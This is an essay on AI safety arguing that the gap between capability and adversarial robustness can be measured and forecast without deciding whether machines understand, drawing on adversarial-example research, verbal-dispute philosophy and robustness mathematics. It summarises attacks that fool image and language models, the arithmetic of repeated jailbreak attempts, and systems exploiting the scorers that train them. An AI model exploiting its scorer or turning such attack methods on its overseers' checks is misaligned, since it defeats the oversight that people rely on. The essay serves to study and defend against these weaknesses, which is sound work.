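# Why the gap between AI capability and robustness matters for safety, whatever "understanding" means

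## The dispute over machine understanding and the argument that risk does not turn on it

Artificial intelligence systems can do a task very well on ordinary inputs and still fail badly when someone deliberately tries to make them fail. Researchers have documented this weakness since 2013 in modern neural networks, the kind of program behind today's image recognisers and chatbots. It is a safety problem because companies build these systems into everyday products and some safety-critical ones. It has also become mixed up with an older philosophical question, whether a machine can understand anything. One argument for separating the two is that a person assessing risk can measure the weakness, forecast it and act on the result without first deciding whether the machine understands.

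OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is a fair example of the weakness. The most advanced language models reach gold-medal standard in olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields, according to Johnson of the University of California San Diego. GPT-5.4 also takes photographs as input. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, slightly altered 1,000 photographs so that a model would mistake each for a different picture chosen in advance. They made one altered version of each, without querying GPT-5.4. In 77.2% of cases, the model described something that matched the chosen picture. When they instead asked it questions about photographs, its accuracy fell from 69.6% on the originals to 21.9% on the altered versions. Across ten commercial models, the attack had an average success rate of 77.1%. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect against it. On the later GPT-5.5,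 the attack succeeded in 64% of cases with no reasoning and 70% with a lot of it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates against models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of up to 93% without querying the target model, and up to 97% after a limited number of queries.

People draw opposite conclusions from such a system. Some conclude that it understands nothing, since anyone who grasped what a photograph shows would not be confused by changes that a person hardly notices. Others conclude that it clearly understands, with flaws. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), takes the second view. When we judge whether other people understand, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*),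 and Chen and his co-authors want the same standard for machines. They give errors little weight because people too have false memories and perceptual illusions. Researchers were almost evenly divided even before the current models existed. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a survey of 480 language-processing researchers, of whom 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

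### How fooling a machine became evidence about its mind

The evidence for the first verdict began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took networks that classified images well and used a program to search for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. They found one for every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, correctly recognised a series of photographs but labelled them all as ostriches after changes too small to see. The researchers named the altered images adversarial examples and wrote of "blind spots". They were puzzled that a network could classify new images correctly yet fail on near-copies of images it got right.

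In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that a network labeled a picture of a panda a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a change to the image too small for people to see. They wrote that such classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" and compared them to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only from the expected viewpoint. To test for real language understanding, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to each passage without changing the correct answer or misleading human readers. The average score of sixteen systems dropped from 75% to 36%.

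By 2020 it was almost routine to infer from an AI system's brittleness that it lacked understanding. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) puts the ostrich pictures just before a section headed "AI doesn't understand", and Mitchell and Krakauer list brittleness among the "key indicators" that earlier AI systems lacked understanding. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco make the inference most explicitly in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (2022), where they say that the panda network has learned spurious correlations and "does not understand the meaning of being a panda".

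The argument that the network does not understand what a panda is, because an invisible alteration changes its answer, assumes that no one who understood would be affected this way. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, collects experiments that count against this assumption. One team made altered images that fooled people who had only a brief look. Another asked people to guess which labels a computer would give to images that looked like nonsense, and they guessed right well above chance. A third trained networks only on adversarial images and found that they then did well on natural ones, which suggests that the networks had picked up real regularities that people cannot see. If so, the panda network has learned something true about pictures of pandas, though not what a person would have learned.

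Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation of adversarial examples that doesn't involve concepts. The simplest classifier multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the total by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The change to each pixel stays invisible however large the image is, but the change in the total grows with the number of pixels. A linear formula is therefore also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and hardly anyone argues over whether such a formula understands images. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a digit-reading network on adversarial examples, which cut its error rate under one attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. It would be odd to say that the network's understanding of digits had improved by the same factor.

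Garrido-Merchán and Blanco grant that training can make networks resist these attacks, but still deny that networks understand, on the grounds that they have no inner experience of what they represent. This argument would apply even to a perfectly robust machine, so it does not depend on the panda example.

Still, some failures reveal how a system reaches its answers. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test of argument comprehension on which BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance. Researchers then found that words such as "not" were clues to the correct answers, and when they removed these clues, BERT did no better than chance. This is good evidence that BERT had not been following the arguments, on almost any account of what following an argument involves.

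### Six terms, and a machine that reads cheques

The terms in this dispute are easy to confuse, but an example helps distinguish them. Suppose a bank reads the amounts on cheques with one of the digit-reading networks that Szegedy and colleagues built.

Capability is how well the system does its task on ordinary inputs, usually reported as an average. The network misread 1.64% of the digits it had not seen before, so its capability is high. Reliability is consistent and predictable behaviour in ordinary use, with no attacker. The bank, for example, wants to know what happens with smudged ink or a dirty scanner. To roughly imitate such conditions, the researchers added random noise to digits that the network had read correctly during training. Noise of size 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, caused no errors.

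Robustness is how well a system performs when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. The researchers had a program search for the most damaging changes to the digits. The changes it found averaged 0.058, little more than half the size of the harmless noise, and the network misread every digit. An optimizing adversary is anything that does this kind of search, such as a patient forger, a program, or a training process that rewards another system for outputs that the network misjudges. Worst-case reliability is how a system behaves on the inputs that are worst for it, and this network's is about as poor as it could be. The capability–robustness gap is the difference between the network's performance on the ordinary digits, where it read all of them correctly, and on the attacked ones, where it read none correctly.

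A bank that had tested the machine only with random noise would have thought it safe to buy. Random noise rarely produces the inputs on which the machine fails, so a forger searches for them instead. Researchers use the term "robustness" in different ways, though. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, use it to cover resistance to both adversaries and highly unusual events.

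### The argument

Its form has a precedent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose view AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* sets out, holds that the main worry about advanced AI is its ability to make high-quality decisions, and that nobody needs to bring in consciousness to state it. The argument about robustness sets aside understanding in the same way:

1. Capability can outrun worst-case reliability.
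2. Deployed systems face optimizing adversaries.
3. Capability and robustness can move at different speeds, so each needs its own forecast.
4. None of these three claims depends on what "understanding" means.

Therefore a risk assessment can proceed without settling whether the system understands.

Premise 1 is only that the gap can occur, which the experiments on GPT-5.4 and the digit reader establish. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues further that we should expect such unevenness from AI, with superhuman insight and surprising errors in the same domain. To overturn the premise, someone would have to show a general link between capability and robustness, either by proving that good enough average performance limits the damage an attacker can do, or by pointing to a long run of highly capable systems that held up against attackers with ample time and full access. A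 single robust system would not be enough, because it would show only that this system has no gap.

The same experiments give little support to premise 2, because the attackers in them were researchers. The premise needs evidence from outside the laboratory, and it will hold more strongly in some settings than in others. Adversaries are to be expected in content moderation, since people who post banned images want them to get through. Nie and colleagues found that their alterations cut the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 caught from 76.3% to 9.1%. The premise is weaker for a tool that a handful of trusted employees use on their own files, and records showing that nobody ever probes such tools would count against it there. Even then, the adversary need not be a person. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points to the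 common practice of training one AI system on scores from another. Training pushes the first system towards whatever scores well, including outputs that score well only because they fool the scorer. Legislators have taken the premise for granted. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist adversarial attack, a standard that the University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* calls impossibly high if read literally.

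Whether premise 3 holds seems to depend on how robustness is measured. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. Robustness on static tests, which reuse a fixed set of attacks, rose closely with capability, while robustness on dynamic tests, in which the attacker adapts to the particular model, had a relatively weak connection with it. Dynamic tests are closer to what an optimizing adversary does, so the result favours the premise. But if dynamic robustness also came to track capability closely across many generations of models, one forecast would cover both. Fast progress on robustness would not by itself refute premise 3, because robustness that is catching up with capability is still improving at a different rate.

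Most of the philosophical objections are to premise 4. Mitchell and Krakauer say that the debate over understanding has "real stakes" for how far people can trust machines to drive cars or diagnose diseases, and Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, observe that evidence about what machines understand already informs claims about their safety. Much of the dispute depends on what "understanding" means. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) separates a sense of the word that requires consciousness from one that does not, and finds that discussions of AI conflate the two. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the question of whether these models understand as dependent on the account of understanding one adopts.

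Premise 4 seems to hold if understanding requires consciousness. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, recalls the old example of a look-up table that holds a suitable reply to every possible input. Maudlin thinks such a table would have no intelligence, but an attacker could never get a wrong answer out of it. People understand a great deal and still fall for illusions.

The other sense is harder to set aside. If understanding roads means having a working causal model of them, a car that understands roads may well cope better with a defaced sign, and an assessor would want to know whether it has such a model. The best reply is that the assessor can look for the causal model without deciding whether having one amounts to understanding. Philosophers have tests for whether a dispute is only about a word, and those tests could be applied here. Premise 4 would be seriously weakened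 if some test of understanding, designed without reference to attacks, predicted worst-case failures better than attacking the system does. Mitchell and Krakauer did not think such a test was available, and judged the existing methods inadequate for settling what language models understand. Several generations of systems would have been deployed while an assessor waited for the answer.

### A modest claim and a strong one

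The argument depends only on the claim that a gap between capability and robustness can exist in any given system, so somebody has to measure it. Some also make the stronger claim that robustness will always lag behind capability, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes about the best case for taking the strong claim seriously, though it stops well short of asserting that claim. After nearly a decade of work on defences, a leading method of 2022 could guarantee correct answers on 77.8% of images in a standard photograph-recognition test against very small alterations, when the best undefended system scored 91.0% on unaltered images. Against somewhat larger alterations, still invisible, the guarantee covered 54.6%, less than AlexNet had scored on unaltered images in 2012. Robust systems also tended to be less accurate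 on ordinary images. Great skill had not protected a superhuman Go program from losing to a trained attacker. The FAR.AI researchers put the probability that adversarial robustness is never solved at 35%, that it is solved only after AI powerful enough to transform society arrives at 45%, and that it is solved before then at 20%. By "solved" they meant only that attackers could not in practice exploit systems to catastrophic effect.

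The FAR.AI researchers also gave reasons for hope. Greater capability often does improve robustness. For instance, image classifiers are harder to fool if they are first trained on large general datasets. The researchers also found it plausible that the systems of the time offered a mere "facsimile of intelligence", and that truly intelligent successors would lack most of these weaknesses. Someone who thinks that present systems understand nothing may expect robustness to come with real understanding, while someone who thinks they already understand has to explain why they are not yet robust. So the strong claim, unlike the modest one, is hard to defend without taking a position on what machines understand. It is also much easier to refute, because a single highly capable system that withstood a determined and well-funded attack would disprove it. In March 2023 the researchers knew of no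 machine-learning system that had done so on any non-trivial task.

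## Philosophical analysis: which part of the question is about words

Philosophers call a dispute verbal when the two sides agree on the facts and differ only over how to use a word. The best-known example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them, and some people argue over whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if going round means passing to its north, east, south and west in turn, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once they separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. Premise 4 would be easy to defend if the dispute over machine understanding were entirely verbal, but only part of it is.

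David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) gives a test for which part of a dispute is about words. The two sides stop using the suspect word and try to state something they still disagree about. This new disagreement must be part of the original one, which for Chalmers means roughly that settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original the same way. If the two sides find such a disagreement, their dispute is substantive, and they can argue about the new statement instead. If they can't, they were probably arguing about a word. For instance, two philosophers who stop using "free will" may still disagree over whether anyone is morally responsible in a world where earlier causes fix every event. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may have no other disagreement about it. When the argument is over what something is, Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition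 its own label, such as "freedom1" and "freedom2", and asking whether the sides disagree about either.

Chalmers allows an exception, since some concepts may be so basic that nobody can state a real disagreement about them without using the word. He also accepts that words can matter in practice, as when a court has to decide what counts as murder. A law that required AI systems to understand their instructions would give lawyers a good reason to argue over "understand". *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that calling a whole philosophical debate merely verbal is a severe charge that carries a heavy burden of proof. The argument about risk doesn't have to make that charge. It holds even if the debate over understanding is substantial, provided that whatever remains of the debate once the word is banned makes no difference to the chance of harm.

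### Banning the word "understands"

Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the debate over language models to a few questions. One is whether it is a category error to speak of understanding in a system that has only associated words with other words. Another is whether such systems form the rich mental models that people rely on, and whether larger systems form better ones. A third is whether, if they don't form such models, an enormous stock of correlations could serve the same purpose. People in this debate use "understanding" in at least four senses: competent performance, a connection between words and the world, an internal causal model, and conscious grasp. A system can understand in one sense but not in another. *Understanding Large Language Models*, for example, observes that a model without satisfactory internal representations may lack understanding on accounts that require them.

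Competent performance is the least mysterious sense of "understanding". *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines a domain as a set of questions, and understanding the domain as being able to answer them satisfactorily. If two people who use the word this way disagree over whether a system understands tax law, they disagree about how it would answer questions on tax law. Banning the word would not settle this disagreement, which is about capability and robustness and bears directly on risk. If the set includes the questions a cunning tax evader would ask, a system that understands the domain is robust in it by definition.

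Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and deliberately replaced it with a game in which an interrogator reads typed answers from two hidden players and tries to tell which is the machine. The interrogator is a kind of adversary, free to ask any question that might expose the machine, but Turing's forecast was about the typical case. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Someone assessing robustness would rather know how the machine did against the best interrogator in the world, with a year to question it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2012), credits the idea of "competence without comprehension" to both Darwin and Turing. That idea separates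 performance from understanding, but it likewise leaves open whether the competence lasts when somebody is working to defeat it.

Those who think that understanding needs a connection to the world disagree about what follows for behaviour. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined being locked in a room with English rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, though he knows no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He dismissed arguments about the meaning of the word as "fancy footwork", because he thought it a plain fact that he understands stories in English and not in Chinese. He may be right. But if his answers match a native speaker's on every question that anyone could pass in, someone outside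 who tries to trick him will do no better than they would against the native speaker. Searle and his critics would still disagree if the word "understanding" were banned, but their disagreement makes no difference to risk.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, don't accept that the answers would be equally good. They define understanding an expression as recovering what the speaker meant to communicate, and argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn this. They imagine a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns, from the statistics of the messages, to reply as one of the islanders would. It can make small talk, and it gets by with vague praise when the other islander describes her new coconut catapult. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give a useful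 answer.

Even without the word "understanding", Bender and Koller still predict that systems trained only on text will fail when an answer depends on connecting words to unfamiliar things. An attacker could use that prediction to look for weaknesses, so an assessor should care whether it is true. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's models do much better. Many of them also fall outside the argument, because they learn from pictures as well as text. But learning from pictures has not made them robust. Nie and colleagues slightly altered photographs and got GPT-5.4 to describe things that were not in them.

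A third group has in mind what goes on inside the system. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as resting on concepts, which are compact mental models of cause and effect that let people predict what would happen in unfamiliar situations. We can ask whether a system contains such a model, and whether its answers depend on it, without using the word "understands". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount how researchers answered this for Othello-GPT, a small system trained to produce legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without the board or the rules. It made legal moves even in the quarter of possible games that the researchers had kept out of its training. They could read the state of all 64 squares almost perfectly from its internal activity. When they altered this internal record,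 for example by changing a black disc to a white one, the system produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Two people who disagreed over whether a medical chatbot had a comparable model of the body would make different predictions about how it would perform on a patient unlike any in its training data. Their disagreement would be about risk, whatever "understanding" means.

Understanding can also mean conscious grasp. *Do Zombies Understand?* describes a being exactly like a person except that it has no conscious experience. Anyone who denies that the being understands must think that understanding requires consciousness, since nothing else separates it from the person. This dispute may be a case of Chalmers's exception, because it is hard to say what the two sides disagree about without using "conscious", "experience" or a synonym. But the being would fall for exactly the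 same tricks as the person. If consciousness has a function in real creatures, such as catching errors, a machine that lacked it would be less robust, and tests could in principle reveal this weakness without settling whether the machine was conscious.

### A precise version of premise 4

Since some disagreements about risk do survive the ban, premise 4 needs a more careful statement. Once an assessor knows a system's capability, its robustness and its exposure to attack, learning whether the system "understands" does not change the probability of harm. If C, R and E stand for those three things and U for the verdict on understanding, then

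P(harm | C, R, E, U) = P(harm | C, R, E).

The equation allows understanding to have a large effect on robustness, as long as R already includes that effect. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *The threats to computing science* (1984), remarked that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. Suppose a navy knows the exact depth at which a submarine's hull gives way. It would learn nothing more about the danger to the crew by deciding whether submarines "swim". Nor would it learn more by analyzing the steel, because the depth already reflects the steel's effect.

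The equation covers only harm that an adversary causes by making the system fail. A system can also do harm while working as its owner wants, and C, R and E would not be enough to predict that harm.

Understanding may also matter on the attacker's side. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an AI system trained on another system's scores is more likely to exploit the scorer if it has situational awareness, which means roughly that it has information about what it is and how people are training and testing it. We can describe this without the word "understands", and the estimate of exposure should account for it.

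### The inputs that nobody has tested

No assessor knows R, which is a problem for this version of the premise. An assessor has only a record of tests, and the system will go on to meet inputs that nobody has tried. *Understanding Understanding* acknowledges this problem with its own definition, since any interesting domain contains far too many questions to check. If the navy has only taken its submarine down to 200 metres, it needs to know about the steel to predict what will happen deeper. In the same way, facts that people group under "understanding", such as whether a system relies on shallow cues, may help predict how it will behave on untested inputs. If they do, Premise 4 would hold only for an assessor who knew everything about the system's behaviour, which no real assessor does.

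Such facts do sometimes predict failures. BERT, the early language model that seemed to follow arguments but relied on words such as "not", also did well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Bender and Koller report that when researchers wrote examples to defeat a system that relied on overlapping words between the two sentences, BERT did significantly worse than chance. The researchers could tell where it would fail because they had the right idea of how it worked.

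We can measure the effect in two models that have equal scores but different mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small network on addition modulo 113, which is like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps round to 13. Early in training, the network had memorised its examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on other sums. After around 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. By then it had a general method. It represented each number as an angle and added the angles using trigonometric formulas, which handled the wrapping automatically. We will call the early version of the network the memoriser and the late version the calculator.

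The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. Suppose the training examples covered 4,000 of them, an assessor tests only those 4,000, and the memoriser guesses at random on the rest. Both versions score 100%. An attacker who picks sums at random from the whole table will get a wrong answer from the memoriser on the first attempt about 68% of the time, and within three attempts about 97% of the time. The attacker will almost never get a wrong answer from the calculator. An assessor who thinks the system is equally likely to be either one should put the chance of a successful attack within three attempts at about 48%. Inspecting the system's internals would change that estimate to about 97% or nearly zero, without changing the test score.

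A more careful assessor would have held back some sums for testing and caught the memoriser without looking inside it. This works well for arithmetic on a small table but less well for a chatbot, because an attacker searches for rare inputs that a sample of held-back questions will usually miss. *Understanding Understanding* suggests asking for explanations, since a good explanation in effect answers many similar questions that nobody asked. This would help if the explanation described the mechanism that produced the answer, but a language model may produce its answer and its explanation by different mechanisms.

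In the arithmetic experiment, looking inside the network was informative even when the assessor had unseen sums to test it on. The researchers switched off different parts of the network at various points in training and found that it learned the general method first. Its score on unseen sums became nearly perfect only later, as training removed the memorised answers, so someone watching only the scores would have learned of the change late.

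### Whether the word adds anything to the mechanism

One reply is that the mechanism does all the predicting. Once the assessor knows that the calculator adds angles, it doesn't help to hear that it understands addition, or that it can't because it has no inner life. The chance of a successful attack stays close to zero either way. This suggests amending the premise. With T for the test results and M for what the assessor knows about the mechanism,

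P(harm | C, T, E, M, U) = P(harm | C, T, E, M).

The amended premise is much easier to believe, but unlike the original, it doesn't let an assessor ignore what goes on inside the machine. Many of the people who ask whether models understand are studying M, so an assessor who dismissed their work because it had "understanding" in the title would lose relevant evidence.

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, give a reason to keep the word anyway. They argue that people attribute understanding to one another because it lets them predict behaviour without knowing the complicated machinery underneath. An employer who decides that an accountant understands tax law can forecast thousands of answers while knowing nothing about the accountant's brain. Since much of M is unknown for any large model, perhaps U is the best summary of it to be had.

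The summary works for people because the abilities it covers usually occur together in them. Language models seem to have some without the others. Beckmann and Queloz think that these models do have something like understanding, in three degrees: they form concepts, they keep track of facts about the world, and they sometimes find the principle behind a set of facts. But they also describe each model as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms running in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of about 92 with separate calculations that the sum ends in 95 and that its last digit is 5. When models judge syllogisms, one mechanism tracks the logical form correctly, but others respond to how plausible the content is and can override it. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument with an absurd premise, such as "all vegetations are institutions", and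 someone could exploit this to make it reason badly.

Othello-GPT also seems to rely less on its record of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough by then. An assessor told that it understands Othello would therefore expect too much of it in the endgame, while one told that it doesn't would expect too little of it in games unlike those in its training. Such a yes-or-no answer is useful only when nothing better is available. Even that answer may be unavailable for language models. Beckmann and Queloz hold that broad success in tests cannot reveal whether a unifying principle or many shallow rules produced it.

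How much of M an assessor can find out is a separate problem. The network that adds angles has only one layer, and Beckmann and Queloz call the Othello work something of a "fruit fly" experiment. Researchers at Anthropic have traced mechanisms in far larger models, but for specific prompts. Another team looked for the parts of a model that matter across many inputs and removed the rest. The model largely lost its ability to recite text word for word but kept most of its logical reasoning. Even the division into deep and shallow mechanisms is uncertain, because some features that people cannot see predict the right answer well. So an assessor will usually have to test the system with attacks as well as look inside it.

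The word "understanding" can also affect risk by changing what people do. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites critics who say that describing AI in human terms exaggerates its capabilities. A hospital that believes its software understands patients may give it more to do and check it less. The assessor should count that danger under exposure, whether or not the hospital's belief is true.

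### People can be fooled too

The reverse argument, that a system does not understand because it is easily fooled, fails because people can understand something and still be easy to fool. Someone who has just measured two lines and found them equal can still see one as longer. A retired accountant can lose their life savings to a caller who claims to be from the bank, and we would not conclude that the accountant did not understand money.

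People seem much harder to fool than machines, but nobody has attacked them in the same way. The FAR.AI researchers suggest that people may also have adversarial examples, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is still a black box. An attacker with a copy of a model can try an enormous number of alterations and calculate which way to shift each pixel, but no one can do that to a person. We know how robust people and machines are only for the inputs that someone has tried.

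People and models still differ. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely heavily on shortcuts, but say that people have a distinctive ability to override them. One way to do this is to look again, which the people fooled by altered images in the experiment Buckner cites had little chance to do. GPT-5.5, by contrast, did no better against altered photographs when it reasoned at length. The scale also differs. A fraud that fools one person will fail on most others, whereas a single altered photograph can fool every copy of a model and often other companies' models. An assessor needs to know about both differences, but doesn't need to decide whether they are differences in understanding.

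### A "facsimile of intelligence" and what it would imply for timelines

If present systems are weak because they lack something essential, much more powerful AI might be a long way off. The FAR.AI researchers considered this possibility in March 2023. They noted that KataGo, the superhuman Go program that their trained attacker had beaten, was known to struggle with positions that need careful counting. With flaws like that, perhaps it was remarkable that such systems beat people at all. If these systems provided only a "facsimile of intelligence", and robustness would come with real intelligence, then AI capable of transforming society was probably still many decades away.

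The researchers were deeply uncertain about this. They expected it to convince mainly people who already thought such AI was distant. But for those who expected such AI soon, they concluded that the next decade was unlikely to bring a solution to robustness, since the previous one had brought limited progress.

If we apply Chalmers's test again and drop the word "intelligence", the facsimile view makes two forecasts: AI will not transform society until it is robust, and robustness is decades away. The first seems weaker, because a system can do valuable research or write software when nobody is attacking it, even if it would fail under attack. GPT-5.4 is already both highly capable and easy to fool. Such a system may be less dangerous because it is easy to fool, but that is a different claim from saying that it is decades away.

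The researchers' own probabilities left only a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before such AI arrived, which gave the first forecast little support. An assessor who concluded that powerful systems were far off because present ones are easy to fool would be counting on decades to fix the problem, and by these figures would probably not have them.

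## Mathematical results: why a good average does not limit the worst case

A system can give the right answer on every input it normally receives and still fail whenever an attacker wants it to. This follows from the definitions of average and adversarial risk, which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set side by side:

average risk = E[L(f(x), y)]

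adversarial risk = E[max L(f(x + δ), y)]

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, y is the correct answer and f(x) is the system's answer. The loss L measures how bad that answer is, and the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. E means the average over ordinary inputs, weighted by how common they are. In the second formula, δ is a change to the input, and the maximum is over every change the attacker can make, such as those that shift no pixel by more than a small amount ε. With the simplest loss, average risk is the error rate, and adversarial risk is the share of ordinary inputs that an attacker can turn into errors.

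Adversarial risk is never lower than average risk, because an attacker can always leave the input alone. But it can be 1 even when average risk is 0. Suppose a program controls a boiler using a thermometer that reports whole degrees. The program handles every whole number correctly but fails on any reading that ends in .01. It never fails in ordinary use, but an attacker who can raise the readings by a hundredth of a degree can make it fail every time.

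Nobody can try every δ on a large network, so researchers usually estimate adversarial risk by attacking the system. The estimate is a lower bound, because a better attack might find more errors. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives an example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. An image classifier with a defence published at a leading security conference was 92% accurate on ordinary images, and the designers' own attack seemed to increase its accuracy. Carlini changed one character in the attack's code, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%. Researchers can sometimes prove that no allowed change would alter an answer, which gives an upper bound on the risk, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that such proofs are often conservative.

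### One bad request, and many attempts

Suppose people send a system 1,000,000 different requests, all equally common, and it gets 100 of them wrong. An ordinary user will see it fail about once in 10,000 uses. An attacker who finds one of those 100 requests can send it repeatedly, and the system will fail every time if it always answers a given request the same way.

If the developer then fixes 99 of the 100, average risk falls to one in a million. An attacker who tries requests at random now needs about 500,000 tries to find the remaining bad one, up from about 10,000, but that request still works just as well. A lower average only makes the search longer, and attackers have much faster methods than random search.

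Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack may fail once and work the next time. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 99.3% in 500. They need 69 attempts for an even chance. Halving the success rate per attempt raises that to 139, which is little protection against an attacker who automates the requests.

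Real attempts aren't independent, and p also varies from one target to another. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes repeated attempts to make language models comply with 159 harmful requests. The formula worked well for each request separately, but for most models the average success rate over all requests rose more slowly, because a few requests had a very low p. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time on half of its targets and never on the other half. Its average success rate on the first attempt is 10%, and putting 10% into the formula gives 88% after 20 attempts. The true figure is 49%, because more attempts help only with the first half of the targets.

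An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts, while one who keeps trying variations of a single bad idea, or whose account the company closes, will succeed less often. Success rates measured over many attempts are therefore better evidence than a calculation from the first attempt.

By the same arithmetic, a small safety test can miss a problem that later appears in use. If one use in 100,000 produces a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of finding it, but it will almost certainly happen within a million uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability of producing a dangerous answer, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities in a small test to the highest in a large deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of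 their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value, but their simulated attackers did not adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar formula for the worst query. If a share F of queries have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

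The boiler program's designer could fix it without making it any less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task where this is impossible.

The correct answer y is +1 or −1, with equal chance. The classifier has one fairly predictive feature, which equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. It also has a large number d of weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with centre ηy and variance 1, where η is small. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of any one weak feature matches y only 51.2% of the time. But when the classifier averages all 10,000, most of the randomness cancels out. The average has centre 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

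Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by 2η, which is 0.06 here. The attacker moves the centre of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features look exactly as they would if the correct answer were the opposite. Their average is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack hardly affects the strong feature, which is still close to +1 or −1.

A cleverer classifier can't escape by detecting the attack. On ordinary inputs, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones 5% of the time, and the weak ones are then right. Under attack, they disagree 95% of the time, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell which situation it is in, so it has to treat all disagreements alike. If its ordinary error is at most 1%, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of disagreements, because always following it would produce 5% error. Under attack, it is then right in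 at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%. It could also sometimes contradict both kinds of feature when they agree, but for the same ordinary error this would gain it less. The general result is

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × ordinary error.

With p at 95%, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 4% ordinary error can be right on at most 76% of attacked inputs. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Robustness therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points in this task. The theorem holds for any classifier, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on, provided that p is at least one half and less than 1 and the attacker can shift every feature by at least 2η.

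*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites this result as a reason to think the most capable systems at any given time may be especially likely to be vulnerable. That follows only if those systems learn from data like these, where the most accurate answer depends on patterns an attacker can reverse.

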